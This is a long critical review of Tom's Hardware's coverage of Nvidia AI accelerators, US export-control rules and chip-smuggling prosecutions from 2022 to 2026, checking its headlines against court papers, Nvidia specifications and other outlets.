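# Tom's Hardware and its reporting on AI chips, export controls and smuggling

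## The publication, the chips and the export rules

Tom's Hardware is an online publication about computer hardware. Thomas Pabst, then a practicing doctor, started it in 1996, and the British publisher Future plc now owns it. It mostly publishes reviews, buying advice and news for people who build or upgrade their own PCs. Since 2022, it has also regularly covered AI accelerators, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, and the US export controls on them, which require a license to send listed chips to certain countries or users. Much of this coverage concerns the manufacturer Nvidia and exports to China, and a good part of it is about smuggling. Researchers in compute governance, who study how to govern AI by controlling computing hardware, cite these stories, so it helps to know who writes them and what evidence supports them.

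### Owners, editors and the paywall

Pabst began with motherboards and processors and soon added graphics cards. According to Tom's Hardware's thirtieth-anniversary history, his breakthrough came in 1997 with an unauthorized pre-release review of Intel's Pentium II. Intel threatened to pull its advertising from two of the publications involved unless they took down their reviews, and later admitted this and apologized.

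The French company Bestofmedia bought the site in April 2007, and Pabst left the following year. David Strom, one of two editors in 2005, recalled in Tom's Hardware's *Tom's 20th Anniversary* that the site was already nearing the end of its time as an independent business that year. TechMediaNetwork bought Bestofmedia in 2013 and renamed itself Purch in 2014, and Future bought Purch's consumer titles in 2018. Avram Piltch edited the site from 2018 until June 2025, when Paul Alcorn, who had led its processor coverage, took over. Alcorn may have started on a trial basis, since Tom's Guide still listed Alcorn as interim editor-in-chief that August in its launch-day story, *Tom's Hardware Premium is the new all-access subscription package*.

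When Future bought Purch, it also acquired AnandTech, a rival of Tom's Hardware founded in 1997 and known for very long technical reviews of chips. Future closed AnandTech on August 30, 2024 and at first promised to keep its articles online, but took them down on August 1, 2025. Most of the old addresses now lead to a forum.

Five days after that, Tom's Hardware launched a paid tier called Premium. News, reviews and guides stay free, while subscribers get what the site calls news analysis, exclusive features, interviews and a database of test results named Bench. The price in 2026 is $29 a year or $7 a month. It is hard to measure how much of the site's writing on export controls is behind the paywall. But Tom's Hardware advertised the "international trade war" as one of Premium's subjects when the tier left beta, and analysis is the paid category, so the longer pieces on the rules are probably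 behind the paywall and the short news stories are probably free. One regular commenter objected that a paywalled article is of little use to anyone who wants to cite it, which is a fair concern for researchers too.

### The Pentium III and "Just Buy It"

The site's reputation for independence owes a lot to its reporting on the 1.13 GHz Pentium III, which Intel had to withdraw. Intel launched the chip on July 31, 2000, and several sites published favorable reviews that day. Pabst instead published an article about a sample that would not work properly, and spent the next few weeks narrowing the problem down. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel Admits Problems With Pentium III 1.13 GHz*, the benchmark Sysmark 2000 crashed in every one of about twenty attempts, while a 1 GHz Pentium III in the same machine completed it. The faster chip also failed every time it was used to compile the Linux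 kernel, but it passed two standard stress tests under Windows 98.

AnandTech's sample passed all its usual tests, and the site at first assumed that Pabst had received a faulty chip. Kyle Bennett of HardOCP, another enthusiast site, then ran the same tests on Pabst's chip, AnandTech's and his own, with an Intel engineer present. All three failed the Linux compilation, which ran from a disk that Pabst had supplied. Intel halted production and shipments at the end of August, and AnandTech credited Pabst with working out the problem.

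Krewell (2000) confirmed the recall in *Intel Recalls 1.13GHz Pentium III*, an article in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, and noted that enthusiast websites had reported the failures first, but did not name them. The chip had already launched and only its relaunch was delayed, but Tom's Hardware credits Pabst on its About page with forcing Intel to postpone the launch by months. Pabst's finding is solid because he had the hardware, ran the tests, and described them well enough for a skeptical competitor to repeat the result.

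The 2018 dispute, over whether to buy Nvidia's new RTX 20 series of gaming cards, went less well. Nvidia had just announced the cards, and no independent tests existed yet. In the Tom's Hardware opinion piece *Just Buy It*, Piltch argued that early adopters' money buys them time with the new technology, and that waiting for prices to fall has its own drawback. He relied on performance figures from Nvidia, which claimed that the RTX 2080 was 35 to 125 percent faster than its predecessor in games at 4K resolution. Forrest had given the opposite advice on the same site that week in *Why You Shouldn't Buy Nvidia's RTX 20-Series Graphics Cards (Yet)*.

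Other hardware journalists were scathing. Steve Burke of the review channel Gamers Nexus objected that nobody knew anything about the cards' performance yet, according to Notebookcheck's *Controversy emerges after tech website Tom's Hardware publishes recommendation to preorder Nvidia*, and later mocked the article in a video. Piltch replied that critics had misunderstood, and that the cards were worth the price if they delivered even half of what Nvidia promised. PCWorld's *Just buy it*, written by someone who had worked with Piltch, criticized nearly everything about the piece but accepted it as a genuine attempt at debate. Critics objected to buying advice based on a manufacturer's unchecked numbers, but neither Notebookcheck nor PCWorld reported any sign that Nvidia was involved in the article. Readers had not forgotten it seven years later, when one posted "JUST BUY IT!" under the site's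 announcement of Premium.

Tom's Hardware makes its money from advertising, subscriptions and affiliate fees, which are commissions that shops pay when a reader buys through one of its links. An article that urges people to buy a graphics card can therefore earn it money. That incentive is much weaker for stories about data-center chips, which nobody buys through such links, although the site still needs early access to the Nvidia gaming cards it reviews.

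### The chips

Nvidia names its data-center chips after their design generation. The A100 (2020) belongs to the Ampere generation and the H100 (2022) to Hopper. The H200 is a Hopper chip with more and faster memory. The B200 and the later, stronger B300 belong to Blackwell, the generation after Hopper. All of these are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first made to draw video games but also suit the arithmetic of AI.

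Nvidia also designed chips specifically for China, reducing their performance to fall within the US limits in force at the time. The A800 is a cut-down A100 and the H800 a cut-down H100. The H20 is a much weaker Hopper chip that Nvidia made after the US tightened the limits.

Tom's Hardware moved easily from PC parts to trade policy because the US export rules restrict chips by technical specification, and its writers already worked with such specifications. In October 2023 the rules even covered a gaming card, the RTX 4090. By the end of that year Nvidia was selling a slower version, the RTX 4090D, in China.

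### The rules from 2022 to 2026

In the timeline that Steve Burke and Benson compiled for Gamers Nexus, the controls on Nvidia's AI chips begin on August 26, 2022, when the US government privately told the company that it now needed a license to ship the A100 and H100 to China. Nvidia disclosed this five days later and warned investors that up to $400 million of expected quarterly sales had become uncertain.

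On October 7, 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, turned the notice into a general rule. The rule covered chips that exceeded limits on both processing speed and the speed of the links between chips, so a chip with slower links could stay legal. News of the A800 came out in November, and news of the H800 the following March.

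BIS closed that gap on October 17, 2023. It dropped the link-speed criterion and judged chips by their processing performance and their performance density, which is performance relative to chip size. The density measure was meant to stop buyers from combining many smaller chips. The A800 and H800 now needed licenses, and by early 2024 Nvidia had the H20 ready to replace them.

The Biden administration's last move, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have capped chip exports to most countries outside a group of 18 allies. The Trump administration rescinded it on May 13, two days before companies would have had to comply. This left some doubt about whether an older requirement, from November 2023, was still in force. That requirement covers companies headquartered in China even when they operate elsewhere. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements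 Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) reports that BIS confirmed in guidance on May 31, 2026 that the requirement had stayed in force and also applied to foreign subsidiaries.

On April 9, 2025, the government told Nvidia that the H20 needed a license too, and Nvidia expected $5.5 billion in charges as a result. On July 14 Nvidia announced that the government had promised to grant the licenses. In August the *Financial Times* reported that Nvidia would pay 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China in return. Two days later Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging local companies not to buy the chip.

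In December 2025 President Trump went much further and announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China, with a 25 percent charge going to the US government. The matching BIS rule took effect on January 15, 2026. According to the law firm Baker McKenzie, the rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips like the H200, provided that the exporter certifies, among other things, that US supply is sufficient. BIS also required that an independent laboratory check every shipment before it leaves the United States, and that applicants list any remote users from China, Russia, Iran and several other places. The government collects the 25 percent as an import duty when the chips, which are made in Taiwan, enter the United States on their way to China. The change did not cover the B200 and B300.

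A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on the same chip in another country without smuggling. BIS (2026) announced a rule against this on November 15, 2026, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now need a license if they go into data centers that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or other countries under a US arms embargo. BIS also added license requirements for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, citing the risk of diversion, which means moving a lawfully sold chip on to a buyer or country without a license. Buyers with a US parent company can qualify for an exclusion.

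### Kinds of story, and who writes them

Burke and Benson cite nineteen Tom's Hardware stories in their timeline. They chose stories that suited their purpose, so the sample isn't random, but it gives some idea of the mix. Nine appear under entries that credit the news to another outlet: Reuters for five, and the *Financial Times*, The Information, DigiTimes and CNBC for one each. These are relayed reports, meaning that their facts come from another outlet's reporting. In August 2025, for instance, Reuters cited unnamed sources in reporting that US officials had hidden tracking devices in shipments of AI servers. The Tom's Hardware headline included "allegedly" and "report claims", and a reader who wants to judge the evidence has to go back to Reuters.

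Other stories are based on government documents, such as the new BIS rule the site covered in October 2023, or on court documents, which matter mostly for the smuggling cases. These stories are easier to check because the documents are usually public. A third group reports specifications or positions that manufacturers have announced. In January 2025, for example, the site reported that Nvidia and the Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade body, objected to the AI Diffusion Rule. Analysis pieces, which the site sells through Premium, add the writer's own interpretation.

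Tom's Hardware made its name with its own tests, but they play a small part in its AI chip coverage. The site mainly tests products that readers might buy, which do not include accelerators sold by the rack to cloud companies. The authority that Pabst earned by testing the Pentium III therefore does not automatically extend to a story about the H20.

As of October 2026, the About page lists fifteen contributing writers, eight of them on news: Anton Shilov, Mark Tyson, Zhiye Liu, Jowi Morales, Kunal Khullar, Hassam Nasir, Zak Killian and Bruno Ferreira. Jon Martindale writes for Premium. Stephen Warwick is the news editor, and Jeffrey Kampman covers graphics chips in everything from laptops to the largest AI installations. The page doesn't list trade law or China policy as anyone's beat.

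For its editorial standards, Tom's Hardware relies mainly on the Editors' Code of Practice, which it promises to follow as a member of the Independent Press Standards Organisation (IPSO), a British press regulator. The code requires publications to correct significant inaccuracies promptly and with due prominence, and to distinguish comment and conjecture from fact. Complaints go first to Future's legal department and then, if unresolved, to IPSO. Future also files an annual statement with IPSO, naming one executive as the responsible person. The site says that it labels paid-for content and that its editors choose products independently. It advertises a score of 100 out of 100 from NewsGuard, a company that rates news outlets.

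The About page has no separate corrections policy, such as a rule on whether a changed article must show what changed. Piltch's 2018 editorial is one example of how the site has handled changes. According to a dated note at the foot, the author made "a few changes" to clarify that reading independent reviews is generally a good idea, but the page no longer shows the original wording.

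## Reports on chip specifications and Nvidia's products for China

The writers at Tom's Hardware based their stories about new accelerators on Nvidia's announcements. Nobody at the site had tested the chips when the stories came out, so the quality of each story depended on how well it explained Nvidia's numbers. The writers know hardware specifications better than any other subject, which should otherwise make these stories the most reliable part of the site's AI coverage.

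### The B200 launch story

Nvidia announced the B200 on March 18, 2024. Jarred Walton, a senior editor who covered graphics chips, reported on it for Tom's Hardware that day in *Nvidia's next-gen AI GPU is 4X faster than Hopper* (2024). According to the rest of the headline, the chip delivers "up to 20 petaflops of compute", or up to 20 quadrillion arithmetic operations per second.

Walton explained in the body of the story that this figure depends on the number format and on sparsity. The B200 can calculate in FP4, which stores each number in four bits and so allows only 16 values. The H100 can't use FP4, and its fastest format is FP8, which uses eight bits per number. Sparsity is a shortcut in which the chip skips half of the numbers because they are zero. It doubles the speed, but only for models whose developers have prepared them for it. Walton told readers to halve the figures to get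 the speed without sparsity, which is called the dense speed.

The H100 reaches 4 petaflops by the same generous method, so the B200 looks five times as fast. The switch to FP4 accounts for a factor of two, since halving the bits doubles the speed. Walton calculated that the B200 is only 2.5 times as fast in FP8. It also has two large pieces of silicon where the H100 has one, so the gain per piece is 25 percent. A careful reader could learn this from the article but not from the headline alone.

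Walton was more cautious still in the table, which listed each B200 in a standard eight-GPU server at 9 petaflops dense and 18 sparse. Only the GPUs in the GB200, a module that joins two B200s to a central processor and allows them more power, reach 20. In *NVIDIA Blackwell Architecture and B200/B100 Accelerators Announced*, Smith (2024) gave 9 petaflops in AnandTech's main table and labeled the figure as dense. Further down, Smith called the GB200's 20 petaflops per GPU a sparse figure, but left out the word when repeating the number.

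Nvidia's own engineers were less careful with the number. Tirumala and Wong's (2024) slides for the Hot Chips conference, *NVIDIA Blackwell Platform*, listed "20 PetaFLOPS FP4 AI" with no mention of sparsity beside it. Tom's Hardware therefore repeated the number as Nvidia advertised it, without inflating it. Tirumala and Wong also reported that two of Nvidia's language models scored about the same on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in FP4 as in a 16-bit format. That makes the FP4 speed relevant to running finished models. It matters much less for training them, which developers at the time mostly did with 16-bit numbers, as Smith noted.

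The "4X" is harder to defend. Under the headline, the site credited the B200 GPU with four times the training performance of its predecessor and 30 times the performance in inference (running a finished model). In the body, Walton wrote that Nvidia claimed these gains for a SuperPOD, a system of 576 GPUs built from GB200 modules. For servers that combine the B200 with ordinary processors, Nvidia claimed at most 3 times the training performance and 15 times the inference performance. Tirumala and Wong's slides present the factor of 30 as a projection for one model with 1.8 trillion parameters, and project a factor of 6 for the older and smaller GPT-3.

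The story also contains two mistakes. Walton wrote that the B200's 18 NVLink connections, which carry data between GPUs, were "eighteen times as many links as H100". The H100 also has 18, as Smith reported the same day, and Nvidia instead doubled the speed of each link. The wrong number may have come from the previous paragraph, which describes an 18-fold speedup in connections between servers. The error was still in the article in October 2026. Walton also wrote that Nvidia classifies uses of the low-precision formats as "Mixture of Experts" models. That term describes models made up of many parts, only a few of which process any given input, and such models can use any number format.

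### The B300 and its question marks

A year later, Walton's headline for the B300 was clearer about the chip's speed. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces Blackwell Ultra B300* (2025) gave it as "15 PFLOPS dense FP4", which specified the type of calculation being measured.

Nvidia had announced little beyond that figure and the size of the memory. Walton asked for more, and Nvidia replied that the B300 was a different chip from the B200, with 1.5 times the FP4 compute. Walton assumed the same increase for the other formats and put a question mark after each inferred number. For FP8, this gave 7.5 petaflops dense and 15 sparse, but the table in *Inside NVIDIA Blackwell Ultra* (Nvidia, 2025) lists 5 and 10, the same as for the B200.

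Those guesses did not mislead readers who noticed the question marks, but the figure for sparse FP4 had none. Walton gave it as 30 petaflops, presumably by doubling the dense speed as usual, while Nvidia's table lists 20. The headline's "1.5X faster than B200" is therefore true of dense FP4, but not of sparse FP4 or FP8.

The B200's listed speed rose from 9 petaflops dense in Walton's first table to 10 in the second. Nvidia's later table also lists 10, for a version that draws up to 1,200 watts, which matches the GPUs in the GB200. Both figures are right, but for different versions, so anyone who cites Tom's Hardware for the B200's speed needs to know which version they mean.

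Tom's Hardware had not tested any of the performance figures in either story. When a reader disputed in the comments Nvidia's claim that a rack of B300s was 30 times as fast at inference as a similar Hopper system, Walton replied, "We haven't tested this," and said someone else would have to.

### From petaflops to the legal limit

The US export rules measure chips by total processing performance (TPP) rather than petaflops. TPP is a chip's dense speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in the format. A petaflop is 1,000 trillion operations per second, so a B200 that runs at 10 petaflops in dense FP4 has a TPP of 10,000 × 4 = 40,000.

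Multiplying by the number of bits cancels out the speed advantage of a smaller format. The B200 is half as fast in FP8 as in FP4, but each number has twice as many bits, so its TPP is still 40,000 (5,000 × 8). The H100 runs at about 2 petaflops in dense FP8, so its TPP is about 16,000. The B200's TPP is 2.5 times as high, the same ratio that Walton calculated for FP8.

The formula has no such protection against sparsity, so anyone who enters the headline's 20 petaflops gets 80,000, twice the correct result. The table below uses Nvidia's later figures.

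| Chip | Correct TPP, from dense speed | Wrong result, from sparse speed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 and H200 (FP8) | 2,000 × 8 = 16,000 | 4,000 × 8 = 32,000 |
| B200 in a GB200 (FP4) | 10,000 × 4 = 40,000 | 20,000 × 4 = 80,000 |
| B300 (FP4) | 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 | 20,000 × 4 = 80,000 |

The importance of the mistake depends on the limit. Since October 2023, chips with a TPP of 4,800 or more have been subject to the license requirement. Smith's table lists the A100 at 312 trillion dense operations per second in a 16-bit format, which gives a TPP of 4,992, just above the limit. The chips in the table above exceed the limit by so much that they are subject to the requirement whether or not their figures are doubled.

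Using a chip's sparse speed to calculate its TPP does change the result under the January 2026 rule for sales to China. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), BIS limited case-by-case review to chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. BIS named the H200 as an example, and its TPP of about 16,000 and bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes per second fall within both limits. With the sparse speed, its TPP would be 32,000, and the rule would seem to exclude the chip BIS wrote it for. The sparse figures also make the B200 and the B300 look equally powerful, although the B300's TPP is 50 percent higher.

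Licensing decisions don't depend on press reports, because exporters must state a chip's TPP in their applications and the independent laboratory confirms it. Readers who compare chips with the limits themselves could be misled, and Walton's tables are much safer for them to use than the headlines.

### The H20 and the B30

Tom's Hardware depends on other outlets and their unnamed sources for reports on chips that Nvidia hasn't announced. In July 2025, shortly after Nvidia announced that it would be able to sell the H20 in China again, Anton Shilov wrote in *Nvidia H20 AI GPU inventory is limited* that the company would sell its remaining stock and make no more. He credited this to The Information, a subscription technology news site.

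Shilov also wrote that the US government now allowed Nvidia and its competitor AMD to sell such chips to China without an export license. This was wrong, since the government had only promised to grant the licenses. The market research firm TrendForce (2025) reported on July 16 that AMD had told Tom's Hardware its license applications were moving forward, so the site had reason to know that licenses were still required.

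The second half of the headline read "Nvidia is making a new B30 model for China". Shilov took this from the *Commercial Times*, a Taiwanese newspaper, which expected a Blackwell chip 10 to 20 percent slower than the H20 and 30 to 40 percent cheaper. According to TrendForce, the newspaper cited supply chain sources and expected shipments in the fourth quarter. TrendForce itself predicted a different product for China, a reduced version of a workstation card. The headline presented the B30 as a fact, and Shilov said only in the last paragraph that Nvidia had confirmed nothing and that readers should take it all "with a grain of salt". The site was more careful in the headline of another story about the same chip, *Nvidia reportedly developing new AI chip for China that meets export controls*.

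Tom's Hardware's reporting changed within weeks. In August, Sayem Ahmed wrote in *Nvidia responds to reports that its H20 GPU for China is ending*, citing Reuters, that Nvidia had reportedly ordered 300,000 more chips from its manufacturer TSMC in late July. If so, the statement that Nvidia would produce no more H20s was out of date almost immediately. The expected successor was now the B30A, which would be much faster than the H20 rather than slower. Ahmed attributed this only to "reports"; Quartz's *Nvidia reportedly paused production on H20 chip for China* traced the name to Reuters.

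Neither forecast came true on schedule. President Trump considered letting Nvidia sell a Blackwell chip called the B30 in China, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*, an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum. In December 2025, Trump approved the older H200 instead.

Ahmed's story was mainly about a new report that H20 production was stopping. Liu reported in *Nvidia Orders Halt to H20 Production After China Directive Against Purchases*, for The Information, that Nvidia had told some suppliers to suspend work on the chip. Ahmed's headline called this "ending production", while Quartz used "paused". Quartz's wording was closer to the evidence, since industry insiders told TrendForce that production was on hold until Nvidia's talks with the Chinese government produced results.

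Ahmed also asked Nvidia whether the H20 was still in production. A spokesperson replied, "We constantly manage our supply chain to address market conditions". Ahmed fairly told readers that this didn't exactly answer the question, but then took it as a sign that there was some truth in the report. The reply seems weak evidence for that, since a company could say the same thing with its factories running normally, and Nvidia gave Reuters the same statement. Reuters' own reporting that Nvidia had also asked Foxconn, another supplier, to stop work was better evidence.

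The most solid part of the story is a quotation from Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, who told journalists in Taipei that a successor to the H20 was up to the US government and that the two sides were talking. His remarks showed that Nvidia wanted to sell a newer chip in China and didn't yet have permission.

Ahmed was less careful in the background paragraphs, writing that the April restrictions made Nvidia write off $5.5 billion. Nvidia had predicted that charge at the time, but the actual figure was $4.5 billion, as Shilov had already reported in the July story.

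### The H200 and the Lunar New Year

After Trump's decision, Nvidia told Chinese customers that it aimed to start shipping H200s before the Lunar New Year holiday in mid-February, according to three unnamed people cited in Reuters' *Nvidia to Ship H200 Chips to China by Mid February* (December 22, 2025). Two of them expected the initial orders to total 5,000 to 10,000 modules, or about 40,000 to 80,000 chips, all from existing stock.

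Luke James relayed the Reuters report in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia prepares shipment of 82,000 AI GPUs to China*. The headline's figure of 82,000 has no visible source, and James's first sentence has "up to 80,000". James credited Reuters but made the plan sound firmer than Reuters had. The article omits the lower estimate of 40,000 chips and says Nvidia was preparing to deliver the whole quantity by the holiday, when Reuters had reported that Nvidia hoped to start shipping by then. James also wrote "the company says" about the number of modules, but in the Reuters report that number came from unnamed sources and Nvidia had said nothing publicly.

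SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia hopes to ship first H200 GPUs to China by February* (2025) handled the same material more carefully, with "hopes" near the start of its headline and "report claims" at the end. James's article did make clear that Beijing had not approved the shipments and that the US decision left out the Blackwell chips. But James also thought Nvidia seemed confident enough to begin preparing deliveries and expected the Chinese authorities to give in.

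*Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (Stan, 2026), published on August 28, reported that the first H200s missed the holiday and reached China about six months late. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of them in a single quarter. But on November 17 Colette Kress, the company's interim chief executive at the time, told investors that it had stopped shipping the chips to China, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (Betz, 2026) reported that Nvidia still had US approval but left Chinese data-center sales out of its forecast for the next quarter. James was right about the chip and the obstacle, but the date he gave depended entirely on a government that had not yet agreed.

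## Reports on chip smuggling

Tom's Hardware relies mostly on prosecutors and other news outlets for its stories about smuggled chips. The US Department of Justice separates what defendants have admitted from what it only alleges, so its announcements are useful for checking the site's wording.

### Stories based on court papers

In December 2025 the US Department of Justice announced that it had broken up a network that smuggled Nvidia chips to China. According to the announcement, *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network*, Alan Hao Hsu and his Houston company, Hao Global, had pleaded guilty in October. Hsu and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. Two other businessmen, Fanyue Gong and Benlin Yuan, had been charged but had yet to stand trial. Prosecutors alleged that people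 working for Gong replaced Nvidia's labels on the chips with the name of a fake company, Sandkyan.

*Two more perps apprehended over smuggling of $160 million of Nvidia chips*, by Mark Tyson of Tom's Hardware, covered the new arrests and credited Bloomberg. The amount, the chips and the fake brand match the release, but the $160 million includes attempted exports, and the headline presents all of it as smuggled. A bigger problem is that the headline uses "perps", short for perpetrators, when only Hsu had pleaded guilty. Tyson wrote "allegedly" in the first sentence but then presented the relabeling by the "smuggling gang" as fact. He also wrote that all three men allegedly worked with employees of a Hong Kong shipping company and a Chinese AI company, while the release contains that allegation only against Gong and Yuan.

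The court papers contain much more than either the release or Tyson's story, including details that a researcher needs to count smuggled chips. The Wire China, a news magazine about Chinese business, found in them that Hsu had paid the computer maker Lenovo a deposit on a $55.6 million order. The order was for 300 circuit boards carrying 800 H100s and 1,600 H200s, or about $23,000 a chip.

On October 1, 2026, federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of the California company Earthmade Computer. The US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million in Export-Controlled Computer* (2026) accuses Lui of smuggling servers with US-made GPUs to China. According to the news agency IANS's *US man charged in $300 million China tech case* (2026), prosecutors allege that Lui sent them through countries such as Malaysia and Singapore in 2023 and 2024, and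 that Earthmade received more than $176 million from two Malaysian shipping companies. In one alleged deal, Lui ordered 27 servers for about $7.6 million and shipped them to Kuala Lumpur, and a co-conspirator later told a Malaysian official that the servers had gone to a buyer in China.

Uko (2026), in *California tech CEO arrested, faces up to 20 years in prison*, reported the arrest for Tom's Hardware the next day. The headline continues "for smuggling $300 million in Nvidia AI servers to China", without "alleged", although its second half attributes the details of the route and the false paperwork to prosecutors. Uko may have followed the department, whose title also says "Arrested for Smuggling". Kovar (2026), writing for the trade publication CRN, was more careful and included "alleged" in the headline, *Feds Arrest Solution Provider Owner In Alleged $300M GPU Server Smuggling Scheme*.

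The prison term in Uko's headline is also slightly wrong. The 20-year maximum applies to each of two conspiracy charges, one over export controls and one over money laundering, while the maximum for smuggling is 10 years. The mention of Nvidia has better support, since Law360's *Feds Claim Calif. Man Smuggled $300M In Servers To China* also reported, citing the department, that the servers held Nvidia components. But Kovar pointed out that the department did not say who made the servers.

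A news story can be wrong even when it quotes an official announcement. IANS quoted John Eisenberg, the US Department of Justice's head of national security, as saying that the Lui indictment described "staged dummy servers to mislead inspectors". Eisenberg had said almost exactly the same about a different case in March, according to the department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. The department's page on Lui now has a different quotation from him. The department edited that page about an hour and a half after publishing it, so it may have reused the old quotation by accident and then replaced it. The dummy servers were probably part of the March case only.

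That case involves Supermicro, a California server manufacturer. Prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, the sales manager Ruei-Tsang Chang and the contractor Ting-Wei Sun with diverting servers to China through a company in Southeast Asia. Tom's Hardware reported in a March 2026 headline that they were accused of smuggling $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware. According to court papers cited by the news agency UNB, the Southeast Asian company ordered servers worth that amount, and at least $510 million worth later went to China. An FBI official quoted by the US Department of Justice did allege a conspiracy to sell "billions of dollars' worth" to Chinese buyers, which gives the headline some support. Still, the lower figure is a better starting point for estimating how much hardware reached China.

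Sun has since pleaded guilty. Jowi Morales reported the plea in October in Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*, again crediting Bloomberg. Morales stated in the headline that Liaw denies the charges, but referred in the text to when "it was discovered that they diverted" the servers, which treats Liaw and Chang as guilty too.

The site has avoided these problems in at least one court story. *Two Chinese nationals arrested in the U.S. over GPU smuggling* presents the accusations against Chuan Geng and Shiwei Yang as accusations. The headline's "over 20 shipments" is also right, because the US Department of Justice counted one shipment in December 2024 and at least 20 before it.

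### Investigations by other outlets

When Tom's Hardware relays another outlet's investigation, readers need to know whose work it is and how sure the original reporters were.

*Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*, a December 2025 Tom's Hardware article by Luke James, cites Bloomberg as its source. The company is Megaspeed, a Singapore business that had become Nvidia's largest buyer in Southeast Asia. Bloomberg reported that Megaspeed had imported more hardware than its declared data centers seemed able to hold, and that US and Singaporean officials were looking into it. The title's "accused of smuggling" is stronger than Bloomberg's reporting. In the text, James wrote more cautiously that officials were examining whether chips had gone to China.

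James's main addition was a useful explanation of why such cases are hard to police. Nvidia sells most of its data-center chips through distributors and server makers, and the authorities mainly enforce the rules at sale and shipment. Chips are much harder to trace once they are inside a server that has shipped. James also listed Nvidia's China-specific chips correctly. But he wrote that the network the Justice Department shut down in late 2025 involved "tens of millions of dollars' worth" of chips. The department had said at least $160 million, and the site had used that figure in a headline the same month. James may have been thinking of the case against Geng and Yang, where "tens of millions" was correct.

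*The New York Times* had investigated Megaspeed earlier. APH Networks' *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI* reproduces the opening of the Tom's Hardware story about that investigation. According to that opening, Megaspeed spent roughly $2 billion on Nvidia processors and allegedly either re-exported them to China or made them available to Chinese companies. Making them available could simply mean renting them out, which was often legal at the time.

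In a March 2026 analysis of the Supermicro case for Tom's Hardware, Jon Martindale wrote that a Singaporean company was accused of smuggling over $2 billion of chips to China. The figure was originally a total for purchases, but the article, like the March headline about Supermicro, presented it as a total for smuggling. Martindale also wrote that "four Americans" faced prison over another case, from November 2025, but the title of the US Department of Justice release on that case refers to US citizens and Chinese nationals.

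Morales handled a *Financial Times* report better in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia slashes list of authorized customers in Asia* covers a new list of approved buyers, which reportedly cut the number of Nvidia's authorized customers there by more than half. Morales put "report claims" in the headline, named the newspaper, and asked Nvidia for comment but received none. He added background on recent raids and arrests, and a remark Huang made in May that Nvidia insists on compliance from its partners.

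The story leaves out several details from Reuters' summary of the *Financial Times* report, published in The Standard as *Nvidia halves Asia buyer list in China chip crackdown FT reports*. The *Financial Times* had three sources, many of the customers removed were companies that rent out AI computing power, and they could reapply after making changes. Reuters also said it could not immediately verify the report.

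Tom's Hardware published *Investigation details how billions' worth of export-restricted Nvidia AI chips are sold* (Ferreira, 2026) behind its Premium paywall in September. Neither the headline nor the subheading, "Much to the surprise of absolutely no-one," names the investigator, so readers without a subscription have little to help them find the original investigation. Eight days earlier, C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, had published a study of diverted Nvidia chips, which may or may not be the investigation in question. Its figures for two of the three routes it examined are far below the billions in the headline: 56 chips worth $1.7 million bought by Chinese universities and research institutes, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million.

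Oliver Haslam reported in October on a much smaller number of chips in Tom's Hardware's *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*. He credited The Information, which had reported that Lava, an Israeli security firm, had identified 32 B300s on China Telecom's network, enough for four standard servers. The subheading says Lava couldn't tell where the chips physically were, but Haslam asked in the text how they had ended up "in a Chinese data center".

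If China Telecom owned the chips, it would have needed a license for them even outside China, because the US requirement covers companies headquartered in China. If they belonged to a customer using China Telecom's network in another country, they might not have been smuggled. "Illegal" in the headline is therefore plausible but goes further than Lava's finding.

### The Nvidia employee in Taiwan

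On July 29, 2026, Martindale reported in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia employee implicated in escalating AI GPU smuggling scandal* that the Taiwanese authorities had detained an Nvidia employee surnamed Chang on suspicion of falsifying business documents. They had searched Chang's home and workplace five days earlier. Martindale explained that prosecutors in Taiwan rely on fraud law because selling restricted chips to China isn't strictly a crime there, but lying about the sale in official documents is. He also stated more than once that Nvidia was not under investigation.

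Taiwanese prosecutors began searching suspects' premises in May and raided Supermicro's Taiwan offices in June. They described their investigation as independent of the American one. In a second US case, prosecutors accused three people of sending servers to China through Thailand. CRN judged in *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case* that those servers probably came from Supermicro too. A phrase like "the Supermicro smuggling scandal" could therefore refer to any of several schemes.

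Tom's Hardware corrected the story early the next morning. According to a dated note at the end, the site changed the headline to reflect "broader trends" in smuggling and altered a passage to clarify that there had been multiple schemes. The site made the correction quickly and openly, but the note gives neither the old headline nor the altered passage. The correction was also incomplete, because the first sentence still connects the employee's detention to "the Supermicro smuggling scandal".

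The site did not correct other mistakes. Martindale wrote that all three defendants in the March case had been detained in the United States. But the US Department of Justice announced only the arrests of Liaw and Sun, and called the sales manager, Ruei-Tsang Chang, a fugitive. Martindale's story was about another Chang, so a reader could easily confuse the two.

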